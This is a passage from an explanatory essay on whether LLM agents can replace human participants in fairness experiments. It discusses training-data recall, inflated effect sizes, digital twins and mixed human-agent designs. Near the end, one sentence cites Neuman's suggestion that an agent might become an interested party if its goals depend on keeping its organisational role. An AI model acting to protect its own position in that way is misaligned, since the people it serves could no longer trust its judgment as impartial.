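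Naming a study does not always have this effect. Two Llama models almost never conformed, with or without the name, unless they had an agreeable persona. gpt-oss-120B did not show the sunk-cost effect, the tendency to continue a failing project because of money already spent, even when the prompt named it. That effect is also famous, so knowing the expected result is evidently not enough to make a model produce it. Naming the study sometimes changed how often a model refused to take part. When gpt-oss-120B had to divide points between groups based on a taste for real painters, naming the study raised its refusal rate from 14 to 24 percent, but when the groups were openly fictional, naming it lowered the rate from 19 to 10 percent.

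A demand effect could be stronger in agents than it was in the original students. A student who guessed that the experiment was about justice still had to guess which answer the researchers wanted, but a model's training data may include both the purpose and the result. Removing the word "justice" would also disguise the study less effectively for a model, because the four principles would still identify it.

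Researchers could give some agent groups the original wording, others the version about committees dividing money, and others the study's name. They could falsely tell a fourth set that most groups in this experiment choose the maximum average. If the votes followed the false statement, the agents would be responding to an expectation rather than to the merits of the principles. Bose proposes a similar test with incorrect study names but has not yet run it.

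### Models that choose differently

The main evidence against recall is that the models disagree. All of them were probably trained on the published result, yet 14 of the 33 groups running on Chinese models chose the maximum floor. Ashery and colleagues make a similar point in their *Reply to “Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage”*. Their populations developed different biases depending on the model, and some Llama 3.1 populations abandoned a letter they had already settled on, without a committed minority pushing them. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) makes a similar argument from tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players choose between cooperating and exploiting each other. The models had learned a great deal about the literature on the game but played it in distinct styles.

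Because the models disagree, they can't all be repeating the majority answer of the student groups. But the Chinese models' votes could still reflect recall of a different source. Rawls's difference principle is much better known than the experiment, and a model that repeats what it learned about justice behind a veil of ignorance might well choose the maximum floor.

Models also differ in how readily they use the information they have, as gpt-oss-120B and the Llama models did in the conformity experiment. The Gemini models could therefore be repeating a published result even if every other model was exercising judgment. The Gemini groups agreed most closely with the students' favourite principle, so evidence about other models does little to rule out recall as the reason for that agreement.

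Ashery and colleagues defend their own experiment on the grounds that an agent cannot learn from the literature which letter will win their game. That defence doesn't carry over well to the fairness experiment, where the winner has been published. They also distinguish their game from the ultimatum game, which has a well-known human result. In their informal tests in early 2024, most models' explanations cited existing research as the basis for their ultimatum choices. A model's account of its own reasons is weak evidence, but it supports the objection that agents may be recalling the published result.

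### Tests that separate recall from judgment

Asking a model for a study's numbers is a better test of what it remembers than asking it to name the study, which shows whether it recognises the task. *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (2026) describes such a test for published research. The model received a paper's reference and main claim, without the data, and had to state the effect size. The researchers flagged answers within 0.05 of the published value on a standard scale, Cohen's *d*, and their overall results largely held up. For the fairness experiment, the test could ask how many of the 34 student groups chose each principle. A model that answers 23, 1, 2 and 1, with seven failures, is very unlikely to be guessing.

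Changing the labels removes some of the cues that could prompt a model to recall the published result. In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026), rewording the ethics questions in a knowledge test reduced accuracy by about 20 percentage points, which suggests that models had relied partly on familiar phrasing. But those questions had correct answers and did not ask for moral judgments. Barrie and Törnberg also doubt that disguising a game prevents a model from recognising its structure. If a group of agents still chose a floor constraint under new names, it could be judging the principles or recognising the experiment.

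A stronger test changes the payoffs so that the remembered answer is no longer a good one. Bin Tareaf did this with an ultimatum game over 100 points. People often reject offers below about a third of the total, although rejecting normally leaves them with nothing. In the altered game, a player who rejected an offer received 40 points, so a player who wanted the most points should have rejected any offer below that. The models faced a fixed series of offers from 10 to 50 points.

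Only one of the 12 models, a small version of DeepSeek-R1, switched from rejecting to accepting offers at the right point. Qwen3-32B rejected offers of up to 30 and accepted 33 and 37, even though rejecting those two would have paid more. This fits recall, because its limit matched the human one and not the new payoffs. The same model also defected in 32 percent of final rounds in a version of the prisoner's dilemma where cooperation always paid best. People often defect in the last round of the ordinary game, but there was no reason to do so in this version.

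Most of the other models' failures do not look like recall. Two moved their limit part of the way, two moved it in the wrong direction, and Qwen3-8B accepted every offer, including 10 points when it could have had 40. Some of these models may not have worked out the payoffs. The models were small enough to run on one consumer graphics card, so the counts are a poor guide to Gemini 2.5 or newer models.

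An experiment's design can also produce behavior that looks like recall. In a game much like Ashery and colleagues', Bin Tareaf's agents settled on a shared name almost at once, and Bin Tareaf at first concluded that they were recalling a known result. But every agent had seen the same ten names in the same order. When each agent received its own shuffled list, five models that had agreed after 50 interactions took between 75 and 129.

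Researchers can generate new payoffs each time so that the altered ones don't become familiar too. *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) describes training models on games with freshly drawn payoff tables. After training, the models' answers barely changed when the researchers reordered the options or added the same amount to every payoff. Memorised answers often fail this check, which a correct calculation should pass.

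An unpublished experiment would avoid the problem, provided the researchers ran the agents before releasing the human results. Comparing models trained before and after a study appeared is difficult. In *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026), nine of 11 benchmarks had no model old enough to serve as a clean comparison. A larger set of 69 models added only a few old, weak ones, and the estimated effect of contamination changed sign depending on how the researchers weighted the test questions. For the fairness experiment, the comparison is impossible with existing commercial models because the first results appeared in 1987. Future models may also have trained on Deck and colleagues' prompts and agent results, which are now online.

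### An altered income problem

The booklet's example becomes a test of recall if everyone in distribution 4 receives more and distributions 1, 2 and 3 stay the same.

| | Distribution 1 | Distribution 3 | Distribution 4, original | Distribution 4, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High (5%) | $32,000 | $31,000 | $21,000 | $23,000 |
| Medium high (10%) | $27,000 | $24,000 | $20,000 | $22,000 |
| Medium (50%) | $24,000 | $21,000 | $19,000 | $20,000 |
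| Medium low (25%) | $13,000 | $16,000 | $16,000 | $19,000 |
| Low (10%) | $12,000 | $14,000 | $15,000 | $17,000 |
| Average | $20,750 | $19,850 | $18,050 | $19,800 |

An agent that repeats the published answer will name a floor constraint with a familiar dollar amount, probably between $10,000 and $13,000. A floor of $12,000 or less still selects distribution 1, and a floor of $13,000 still selects distribution 3, because distribution 3's average is $50 higher than that of the altered distribution 4.

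Moving from distribution 3 to the altered distribution 4 lowers the average income by $50 and raises the lowest by $3,000. For a fairly cautious person, whose utility is minus one divided by income, distribution 3 is worth as much as a guaranteed income of about $19,100. The original distribution 4 was worth only about $17,900 to this person, but the altered one is worth about $19,700, so a fresh calculation changes the best choice from distribution 3 to distribution 4.

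An agent that chooses distribution 4 may be reciting Rawls instead of judging for itself, but it would then choose distribution 4 in the original table too. Each agent should therefore see both tables, in separate runs with no shared memory. An agent that weighs the gains against the losses may switch from 3 in the original table to 4 in the other, while one that repeats a remembered answer, whether 3 or 4, will choose the same distribution both times. The test should use the agents' individual choices, because agents do not see the distributions before the group vote.

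An agent could also stay with distribution 3 on principle, because it believes that everyone needs $13,000 and that income above this amount matters little. To test whether it is reasoning or recalling, the researcher can multiply all the incomes and the stated cost of living by seven and express them in an invented currency. An agent that reasoned its way to the minimum should now ask for about 91,000. One that still asks for 13,000, although every distribution now meets that floor, is probably repeating a number from its training data.

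## Whether agents can stand in for people in research

Whether agents can stand in for people depends on what the researcher uses them for, because different uses require agents to match people in different ways. An agent that only recalls a published result could still help a researcher find a confusing sentence in her instructions, but it would not help her find out how students respond to a version of the experiment that nobody has run.

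| Use | Example from the fairness experiment | Match needed |
|---|---|---|
| Piloting | Finding faults in the booklet, or picking the most promising of several versions | None for finding faults; a response match in direction for picking a version |
| Predicting an average effect | How much harsher poverty raises support for the maximum floor | A response match in direction and size |
| Estimating the spread of opinion | What share of groups would choose each principle | A distributional match |
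| Replacing participants | Publishing a finding about students without recruiting any | Every match the finding depends on, in conditions where nobody has checked it |

Agents' mistakes do the least harm in a pilot, where the later study with people can expose them, and the most when agents replace people, because nothing in the study would reveal them. The most common choice in the Gemini groups matched people's, which suggests that agents can show which principle is likely to win. Of the uses in the table, that is enough only for finding faults.

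### The case for using agents

Agents are cheaper than human participants. In a worked example in *Introduction to Mixed-Subjects Designs with the mixedsubjects Package*, van Loon and Kanopka (2026) assume that a human answer costs $5 and a model's prediction costs one cent. Running the 960-group experiment proposed earlier with students would require 4,800 of them, each for a full session.

Researchers also have more control over agents than over people. They can show an agent a discussion, erase its memory, and show it the same discussion with one remark removed, whereas a student would remember the first version.

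Agents also reproduce many published findings. Cui, Li and Zhou (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?*, used GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 to repeat 156 experiments from leading social science journals. In these experiments, participants read a scenario and answer questions about it. Depending on the model, 73 to 81 percent of the main effects (the average difference that one change in an experiment makes) replicated.

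New human participants may reproduce published findings less often than AI agents do. In *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026) tried to replicate published findings and measured success in 13 ways, which gave rates from 29 to 75 percent, with a median of 49 percent. The comparison with Cui and colleagues is only rough because the two teams used different sets of studies.

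Models can also predict how large effects are relative to one another. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues asked GPT-4 to simulate Americans' answers in 70 survey experiments. The predicted and actual effects had a correlation of 0.85, where 1 means they rise and fall together perfectly. Human forecasters did no better. The correlation stayed high for experiments that were still unpublished when GPT-4's training data ended, so recall cannot fully explain the model's accuracy.

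Larger models often do better at this kind of test. In *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions*, a small Qwen model replicated three of nine laboratory experiments in operations management, and a large one replicated seven. It is reasonable to expect models released since then to replicate more, though perhaps not in fairness experiments, because the most capable models in the pirate task matched people less closely than some smaller ones did.

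### Digital twins

Many simulations give the model only a few facts about an imaginary person. A digital twin is an agent given a lot of information about one real person, such as an interview transcript or earlier survey answers. Park and colleagues, in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024), built twins of about 1,000 people from in-depth interviews.

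People do not always repeat their own answers, so Park and colleagues divided each twin's accuracy by the person's own consistency two weeks later. If a person repeats 80 percent of her answers and her twin gets 68 percent right, the twin scores 85 percent. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) report in *This human study did not involve human subjects* that the twins in the study also scored 85 percent on the General Social Survey, a long-running American questionnaire. Toubia and colleagues, who recruited 2,058 people, reached 88 percent on behavioural economics experiments.

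This score sensibly allows for human inconsistency, but twins can score higher by being too uniform. Suppose every student has a 70 percent chance of ranking the floor constraint first each time they are asked, and a 30 percent chance of ranking the maximum average first. Each student will then give the same answer twice 58 percent of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). Twins that always name the floor constraint will be right 70 percent of the time and score 121 percent (70 ÷ 58), even though they are unanimous and the students split 70 to 30.

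Twins also save less money than they seem to, because someone has to interview the real people first. They make most sense for follow-up work. A researcher who had already interviewed 500 students could try 20 new versions of the booklet on the students' twins, then test the best two with people. Groups of twins would also start with some of the real disagreements about redistribution that Deck and colleagues' single student persona leaves out.

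### Effects that people did not show

A high replication rate means little if agents also show effects where people showed none. When the original human study had found no significant effect, Cui and colleagues' models still produced one 68 to 83 percent of the time, about as often as when the human study had found one.

This is a serious problem for piloting. Suppose a researcher has 20 ideas for changing the fairness experiment, of which ten would affect people's choices and ten would not. If agents show a significant effect for 75 percent of each group, she will keep seven or eight ideas from each, and her shortlist will be no better than a random one.

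Cui and colleagues suggest that the models' answers may contain less noise, so studies using models could detect small effects that the human studies missed. That could explain some of the cases, but they also acknowledge the risk of overestimation. Human replications point to the same risk, because if only about half of published effects reappear with new people, a faithful substitute should reproduce only about half of them.

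The effects found with models are also too large. Cui and colleagues' models produced effects two to three times as large as the human ones. Steve Bickley, a researcher at Queensland University of Technology, notes that the effects GPT-4 predicted for the 70 survey experiments were about twice their actual size.

Agents can exaggerate an effect even when their average answer changes as much as people's does. Researchers often measure an effect by dividing the difference between two averages by the standard deviation of the answers. Suppose a new booklet raises the average floor by $1,500 among both students and agents. If the standard deviation is $4,500 for students and $1,500 for agents, the effect is 0.33 for students and 1.0 for agents. Almeida, Nunes and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the psychology of LLMs' Moral and Legal Reasoning*, repeated eight studies with four models and found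 that the models exaggerated human effects, partly because their answers varied less.

Exaggerated effects make agents a poor guide to how many people a study needs, although a Stanford (2025) article lists estimating sample size among the uses of simulation. If a simulation with agents produces an effect of 0.4, a researcher will recruit about 100 people for each of two conditions to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it. If the true effect is 0.2, that chance falls to 29 percent, and restoring it to 80 percent would take almost 400 people per condition. She could halve the simulated effect before planning, but the right correction may differ by topic.

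Ranking several versions by their predicted effects is safer than keeping every version with a significant result. The correlation of 0.85 supports ranking because doubling every predicted effect would not change the order. Ranking will be less reliable when the real effects are small and close together, as they probably were in Frohlich and Oppenheimer's versions.

### Interactions, sensitive topics and missing variation

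An interaction occurs when one factor changes the effect of another, as when the effort instructions in Michelbach and colleagues' study affected white students much more than minority students. Only 46 to 63 percent of the interactions in Cui and colleagues' collection replicated. Yeykelis and colleagues, in *Using Large Language Models to Create AI Personas for Replication* (2024), reproduced 84 of 111 main effects (76 percent) but only six of 22 interactions (27 percent). With so few interactions, the underlying rate could be anywhere from about 13 to 48 percent. Deck and colleagues give the interaction rate as 68 percent, but that is the rate for all 133 findings, including main effects.

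Yeykelis and colleagues reply that interactions replicate less often among people too, since they are harder to detect and depend more on context. This is a good reason to doubt some of the original findings, but it explains the agents' failure to reproduce them less well, because anyone can run enough agents to detect a small interaction. A researcher who wants to know whether harsher poverty affects Republicans and Democrats differently should not rely on agents alone.

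Replication rates also fell on socially sensitive topics such as race, gender and ethics. Hullman and colleagues report one such drop in the rate for main effects, from 77 to 42 percent. Distributive justice is an ethical question, and people's politics affect how they answer it, so the lower figure may be a better guide to fairness experiments than the overall rate.

Several studies that Hullman and colleagues review also found less variation in models' answers than in people's. Training on individual human answers may help. *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, by Kolluri, Wu and colleagues, describes a dataset of 2.9 million answers from 400,491 people in 210 experiments. Their strongest trained model's predictions were 36 percent more aligned with the distribution of human answers in experiments that were not in its training data.

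That result is more encouraging than the one from Han and colleagues. Their models were trained on 1,190 examples and mostly learned to give the most common answer. The difference in scale is a plausible reason. Frohlich and Oppenheimer's project provides only 88 group choices, so a model of group decisions about fairness would have to learn mostly from other experiments. Studies used for training are also less useful for testing. *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* trains on 63 studies from Cui and colleagues' collection, so reproducing those 63 would no longer be good evidence that this model can predict something new.

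### Correlations that hide disagreement

In 2023, Dillion and colleagues reported a correlation of 0.95 between GPT-3.5's moral ratings and people's, and suggested that models might sometimes replace participants. Matthew Grizzard and colleagues later compared two OpenAI models' ratings of 60 moral, immoral and neutral situations with ratings from 940 people. The correlations were again high, but Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) reports clear gaps between the models' ratings and the human averages in 52 of the 60 situations.

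Both results can be true because a correlation ignores differences in scale. Suppose people rate five acts at −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, and a model rates them at −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4. The correlation is 1, although the ratings match only for the neutral act. Grizzard's models similarly rated bad acts as worse than people did and good acts as better. They also rated neutral acts more favourably than people did.

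One model used only nine different scores for the 60 situations and the other used 16, while the human ratings had 57 different values. Averaging may explain some of this difference, because an average over many people can take almost any value. Still, the models gave identical scores to situations that people judged very differently.

A correlation between averages is the right measure when a researcher only wants to rank things, so defenders of simulation can fairly cite it for choosing between pilot versions. It doesn't help estimate the spread of opinion, because it contains no information about how many people disagree with each average. An act that everyone rates at 0 has the same average as one that half rate at −4 and half at 4.

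### What replacement would require

Hullman and colleagues, drawing on work by Ludwig and colleagues, give two conditions under which model answers could simply replace human ones. The model must not have trained on the scenarios to which the researcher wants to generalize, and substituting its answers must not change the quantities she is estimating. The second condition can fail even when the model is accurate on average.

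Suppose agents playing Democrats name floors that are $1,000 too high, and an equal number playing Republicans name floors that are $1,000 too low. The overall average is right, but the difference between the parties is $2,000 too large. In a simulation by Egami and colleagues, a model labelled 90 percent of cases correctly, but analyses using its labels could be off by about 30 percent. The 95 percent confidence intervals from those analyses contained the true value only about 40 percent of the time.

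A researcher can check for such errors only by collecting human answers, and if she had enough of them to rule the errors out, she would not need the agents. It is therefore very hard to justify fully replacing people with agents for a new question. A more promising approach is to collect some human answers and use them to correct the agents.

### Combining a few people with many agents

Broska, Howes and van Loon (2025), in *The Mixed Subjects Design*, treat human answers as the standard and model predictions as extra information that may be wrong. They use a method called prediction-powered inference. In its simplest form, it estimates an average as follows:

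estimate = average agent answer + average of (human answer − agent answer)

The first average comes from a large set of agents. The second comes from a smaller set of pairs, in which a person and an agent with that person's background answer the same question. If agents name floors that are $2,000 too high, the first average will be $2,000 too high and the second will subtract $2,000. The estimate can therefore be centred on the right value even if the agents are inaccurate.

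Suppose a researcher wants to know the average floor that students at a university would choose individually. She asks 100 students, pairs each with an agent, and runs another 10,000 agents with backgrounds drawn from the same student body. The students' floors average $11,200, with a standard deviation of $4,800. The standard error, which is how far an estimate typically falls from the true value by chance, is therefore $480 for the 100 students alone. The table shows three sets of agents she might get.

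| | Agents that partly track the students | Agents that all name $13,000 | Agents that vary at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the 10,000 agents | $13,000 | $13,000 | $13,000 |
| Average of the 100 paired agents | $12,900 | $13,000 | $13,100 |
| Correction from the pairs | −$1,700 | −$1,800 | −$1,900 |
| Estimate | $11,300 | $11,200 | $11,100 |
| Standard error | $385 | $480 | $520 |
| Equivalent number of students | 155 | 100 | 85 |

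In the first column, the agents' predictions correlate at 0.6 with the students' answers. The paired agents average $100 less than the full set, which suggests that the 100 students happen to favour slightly lower floors than the student body does. The method therefore raises the estimate from $11,200 to $11,300. The new estimate is also more precise, because its human sample is needed only to measure the part of the students' variation that the agents failed to predict.

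In the second column, the correction removes the agents' whole $1,800 error, but the corrected estimate is just the average of the 100 students' answers. Subtracting the same number from every student's answer leaves the variation between students unchanged, so neither 10,000 agents nor a million would make the estimate more precise.

The agents in the third column vary, with a standard deviation of $2,000, but their variation is unrelated to which students want a high floor, so they make the estimate worse. A higher temperature would do the same if it only made the answers more random. Giving every agent the same student persona, as Deck and colleagues did, would not help either, because the agents would have no information about how one student differs from another.

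Newer versions of the method multiply the agents' contribution by a weight, which the researcher estimates from the pairs. If the agents' variation is noise, the weight should be close to zero and the estimate returns to the human average. The weight largely keeps bad predictions from making the estimate worse, but agents that all give the same answer still add no information.

Near-unanimity among agents is almost as bad as unanimity. Suppose 57 percent of students rank the floor constraint first, as in the original experiments, while 95 percent of agents do. Even if every dissenting agent is paired with a dissenting student and the researcher gives the agents' answers the best weight, adding them makes 100 students only as informative as about 108. If 99 percent of agents favour the floor constraint, the limit is about 101. The Gemini groups looked decisive because they were so uniform,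 and that uniformity would make them nearly useless for this purpose.

### How much the method gains in practice

With a very large set of agents and well-scaled predictions, the effective sample size is *n* / (1 − *R*²), where *n* is the number of people and *R*² is the share of the variation in their answers that the agents predict. If *R*² is 0.1, 100 people with agents are as informative as 111 people without them. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives a similar planning rule, in which the number of people needed falls by a fraction of about *R*². Its formulas worked well in simulations but were less accurate with fewer than 20 human observations. A study of group votes could easily have fewer than 20, since five students produce only one vote, and the basic version of the experiment had 14 North American groups.

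Gains with real data have been modest. Broska and colleagues added 100,000 predictions to 10,000 human decisions in moral dilemmas, which increased the effective sample size to at most 11,275, according to Hullman and colleagues. Wei and Zhu (2026), in *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys*, tested 83 questions from two large American surveys. The best language models increased the effective sample size for estimating averages by less than 3 percent, while statistical models trained on human answers to the same questions increased it by 7 to 12 percent.

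Language models did better than statistical models when there was little human data to train on. On a question about people's own health, GPT-5-mini's predictions had a correlation of 0.44 with the real answers. A statistical model matched that only after training on data from nearly 1,000 people. A new fairness experiment has no earlier answers to train on, so a language model could be worth using for it.

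Cheap predictions don't necessarily save money. In van Loon and Kanopka's example, the best use of a $5,000 budget is to recruit 970 people and buy two predictions for each of 7,500 extra cases, which gives the precision of about 1,900 people. But the example uses invented predictions whose correlations with the answers are 0.64 and 0.77 in the two conditions, much higher than GPT-5-mini's. The extra predictions cost $150, enough to recruit 30 more people. If they increased the effective sample size by only 3 percent, 970 people would give the precision of 999, about the same as spending the whole budget on 1,000 people.

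The original experiments suggest that agents might help more in estimating the dollar floors that groups set than in estimating students' initial support for the floor constraint. Students' backgrounds explained only about 3 percent of the variation in that support. Agents that used this information perfectly would make an estimate from 100 students about as precise as one from 103 students without agents. Members' attitudes to redistribution explained 44 percent of the variation in the floors. Predictions that good would make an estimate from 100 groups about as precise as one from almost 180, although a relationship found in one set of groups usually predicts less well in another. A researcher should therefore give the agents each student's views on redistribution and use the agents' predictions to estimate the floor. She should also try an ordinary statistical model, which might do as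 well.

The correction assumes that the people and the agents' backgrounds come from the same population, and it cannot repair a biased human sample. If the experimenters stop the students after five minutes, the estimate will describe students who had only five minutes. The human answers used for the correction must not be in the model's training data, so the published results from the 1980s and 1990s are a poor choice.

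### What a fairness study with agents should report

Researchers should report the exact version of each model and the dates of the runs because, as Bickley points out, companies change and retire models without notice. They should publish every prompt in every language, along with the temperature, the memory limits and the rules for discussion and voting. They should also report results separately for each model, rather than combining the counts as Deck and colleagues did.

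To guard against translation hacking, researchers should also report results from reasonable alternatives to the main set-up, including those that gave less human-like answers. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Arti-“fickle” Intelligence*, propose guidelines for judging when a model has succeeded or failed at a task. For a fairness study, researchers should decide before seeing the results which kind of match would count as success and how close it must be.

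Any claim about people needs a new human sample from the population it concerns. Data from students in Maryland, for example, can't show whether agents match voters in Mexico. The need is greater outside the West, where models tend to underestimate people's moral concerns, according to a study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* described by Dolan (2026). The human participants should face the same options and rules as the agents. The study should also report how often the participants agree with one another, since agents can't be expected to predict individual answers when people themselves answer inconsistently.

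Questions on which people disagree need a separate score. If agents match 95 percent of human answers on 80 easy questions and 50 percent on 20 contested ones, their overall score is 86 percent. Yet if the contested questions have two options, the agents do no better on them than a coin toss. Researchers should identify contested questions from the human answers alone, for example as those where the most popular answer gets less than two-thirds of the votes. In the fairness experiment, students disagreed much more about the size of the floor than about the choice of principle, so a study that scores only the principle leaves out the harder test.

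## Whether agreement with people is the right standard

If agents chose principles exactly as students do, that would be evidence that the agents are fair only if the students had chosen fairly. Frohlich and Oppenheimer argue that the students did. Even if they are right, their argument doesn't settle whether the agents' votes add anything to the students'.

### The ethical argument of *Choosing Justice*

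Frohlich and Oppenheimer start from a premise they find in both Rawls and Harsanyi, that a principle of justice is valid if everyone would accept it under ideally impartial conditions. A laboratory can only approximate those conditions, so unanimous acceptance there by people with different values gives a principle a claim to be just but doesn't prove that it is. Conversely, a principle that can't win substantial support under these conditions is presumably not valid. This counts against the maximum floor principle, which one group in 81 chose.

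Frohlich and Oppenheimer wanted real groups because a philosopher who imagines the choice alone brings in her own values. They quote Hare's complaint that the people behind Rawls's veil are "replicas of Rawls himself". The same complaint applies to five agents that run on one model, so in this respect such a group is closer to the thought experiment than to the laboratory version they designed to improve on it.

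They also tested three other explanations that would undermine their claim. The first was that the students agreed only because they were so alike, but the Polish and North American students differed significantly in their motives, economic aspirations and attitudes to risk and minorities. The second was that the students' backgrounds explained what their groups chose, which would mean that the veil had failed, but background had little effect. The third was that the procedure pushed groups towards one answer whatever their members wanted, but each group's choice was linked to its members' earlier rankings.

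The last two tests are harder to separate than this suggests. Frohlich and Oppenheimer report a weak link between support for redistribution and a group's choice of principle, which they take as a sign that the groups followed their members' preferences. The same link could equally suggest that students' political views still influenced their choices behind the veil of ignorance, which would count against the experiment.

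### From what people choose to what is just

Deck and colleagues criticise studies that treat agreement with a human consensus as proof that a model is ethically adequate. They compare this to the naturalistic fallacy, by which they mean inferring what ought to be from what is. In many societies, most people once accepted slavery, and a model that accurately reproduced their opinions would not have been just.

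Frohlich and Oppenheimer don't make this mistake in its simple form. They agree that an opinion poll can't settle what is just, since people who know their own interests will favour them. Their argument also assumes that impartial agreement makes a principle of justice valid, so it doesn't derive an "ought" from facts alone. A critic has to reject that assumption or deny that the experiment was impartial enough.

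Unanimous agreement behind a veil of ignorance may not make an arrangement just. A group of 1,000 people behind the veil could all accept an arrangement that makes 999 of them slightly richer and enslaves one, chosen by lot. Each of them has considered every position and accepted the risk, but the arrangement still seems unjust. A defender could reply that truly impartial people would never agree to it. But then the defender is using a view about justice to decide which agreements count, when we were supposed to learn what justice requires from the agreements.

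A more modest claim is still defensible, and it is close to the one Frohlich and Oppenheimer make. They call their result presumptive evidence and expect later experiments to correct it. If different populations chose different principles, Frohlich and Oppenheimer would consider whether justice depends on a society's values.

Baderin (2013), in *Political Theory, Public Opinion and Real Politics*, distinguishes three reasons to care what people think: their opinions can be a source of knowledge, they limit what is feasible, and considering them can make decisions more democratic. Only the first reason could apply to agents' opinions. Agents won't have to live under the rule, so their approval doesn't show that people would put up with it, and they aren't citizens whose consent a government needs.

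### Agents as impartial judges

The best argument for listening to agents is that they have no income or class to protect. To judge impartially, a student has to ignore such interests or be kept from knowing them.

Research with people suggests that judgments of fairness can depend on whether the judges have a stake and know their own position. In *Whose Impartiality?*, Aguiar, Becker and Miller (2013) compared three kinds of judge. Veiled stakeholders would receive a share but didn't know which one. Involved spectators had no stake but knew their own position in society, and detached observers had neither a stake nor that knowledge. The detached observers proposed significantly more equal distributions than the other two groups. The involved spectators tended to favour people in the same position as themselves. Attitudes to risk partly explained why the veiled stakeholders were less egalitarian,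 which suggests that people behind a veil still act partly out of self-interest.

If agents are like detached observers, they should favour equality more than the students did. The Gemini groups' choices of principle show no sign of this, while the groups running on Chinese models often chose the maximum floor. None of the models has a stake in the outcome, so the lack of a stake can't explain this difference.

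Neuman (2026), in *Justice After Identity*, makes the more ambitious suggestion that a language model might reach impartiality by combining what it has learned about very many identities, rather than by hiding identities as Rawls's veil does. Neuman calls this a "view from everywhere" but treats it as a hypothesis, and gives less flattering explanations for a model's apparent impartiality. A model might be repeating the opinions of educated English-speaking professionals, who write a large share of its training text, or its developer might have rewarded it for sounding fair and inclusive.

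To separate these explanations, Neuman proposes comparing people with base models and fine-tuned models. A base model has only learned to continue text, while a fine-tuned one has had further training to follow instructions and give answers its developer prefers. If a concern for the worst-off is already strong in the base model, it probably comes from the training text. If it appears only after fine-tuning, it more likely comes from the developer's choices. Neuman announces data from this comparison in the abstract, but the paper contains only the design.

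The design itself is useful. A model would face the same decision without an assigned identity, as a rich or poor person, and behind a veil of ignorance. One veiled version would give it an equal chance of being anyone, because Harsanyi's reasoning and Rawls's may then lead to different answers. Other versions would replace familiar groups with invented ones, such as Orins and Belans, or make a historically dominant group the poorest. A model that follows the facts should protect whichever group is worst off. Passing would not prove that a model's judgment is sound, since it could ignore identity and still apply a bad principle to everyone.

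*Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) compared models with people on dilemmas in which moral concerns, such as loyalty, conflict. Larger and more capable models differed more from people, and models from the same company tended to differ in similar ways. Fine-tuning could explain this pattern, but the study did not compare models before and after fine-tuning, so it can't confirm the cause.

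### Why agents' agreement adds little support

Agreement between agents and people makes a verdict more likely to be right only if the agents aren't repeating what people have said. Suppose a student group picks the more just of two principles 70 percent of the time, and nothing else favours either principle. If an equally reliable agent group independently reaches the same verdict, the chance that the verdict is right rises from 70 to about 84 percent. If the agents have only absorbed the verdict from human writing, the chance stays at 70 percent.

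People also learn their morals from others, so no human group is fully independent either. But the students had at least led different lives.

Some evidence suggests that models stay close to the text they learned from. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) confirmed that models' moral ratings matched people's on 30 familiar scenarios, then made small changes to the wording that altered the meaning. People rated campaigning for the release of rightfully convicted prisoners as much less moral than campaigning for the release of wrongfully convicted ones, while the models rated the two about equally. However, the more recent *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) concludes that models have substantial moral knowledge and that even some small ones reason well when researchers question them in a better way. A model that reasons well could find a good argument that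 people had missed. But then the argument itself should persuade people, since they can check it, and the number of agents that voted for it is irrelevant.

The agents also do badly on Frohlich and Oppenheimer's own tests, under which a group's choice of principle should not depend on its members' backgrounds. An agent's closest equivalent to a background is the model it runs on, and the model strongly affected which principle a group chose. By that standard, the agents' agreement is weaker evidence of what is fair than the students' agreement.

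Agents also have no stake to set aside, whereas a student who votes for a floor accepts that she may earn less because of it. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the related point that people's moral decisions affect their own lives, while a model's don't. Part of the case for the floor constraint is that students in the production version kept supporting it after it had taxed their earnings, and agents can't provide that kind of evidence. An agent with no stake can also still judge badly.

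Even this limited impartiality may not last. Neuman points out that an agent could become another interested party if it has a lasting role in an organisation and goals that depend on keeping that role.

### People choosing principles for an AI assistant

An earlier experiment used the veil differently: it had people choose the principle that an AI system would follow. *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles* (Weidinger, McKee and colleagues, 2023) reports five studies with 2,508 people recruited online. Each participant harvested trees in a group of four, and some fields had many more trees than others. An AI assistant could either help the players with the poorest fields or collect as many trees as possible, which meant helping those with the richest. Some participants chose between these principles before they knew which field they had, and others chose afterwards.

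In four of the five studies, people behind the veil were more likely to help the worst-off. The exception was the study that called the options "Principle A" and "Principle B" and showed only charts of their effects, so the veil's effect may depend partly on the words used to describe the choice. In the first study, whether people mentioned fairness when explaining their choice accounted for 51 percent of the variation in choices, while their attitude to risk accounted for 6.5 percent. But people gave these explanations after choosing, and someone who has just helped the poorest player will naturally call that choice fair.

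The researchers then assigned each person a new field and asked whether they would choose the same principle again. In the second study, 66 percent of those who had chosen to help the worst-off from behind the veil kept to that choice when it would no longer benefit them, compared with 30 percent of those who had known their position from the start. The question was hypothetical, so people gave up nothing by keeping to the principle, but the gap is large.

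Most people behind this veil favoured the worst-off, while almost none of Frohlich and Oppenheimer's groups chose to maximise the floor. The available options probably explain much of the difference, since people behind this veil could choose between only two principles, with no compromise between them. The assistant's help was also a bonus, so nobody had to give up anything they had earned.

Weidinger and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence can't settle which principles AI systems should follow, and they recommend testing mixed principles next. Deck and colleagues' later experiment includes mixed principles, but it has agents choose instead of people.

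### When agents decide for people

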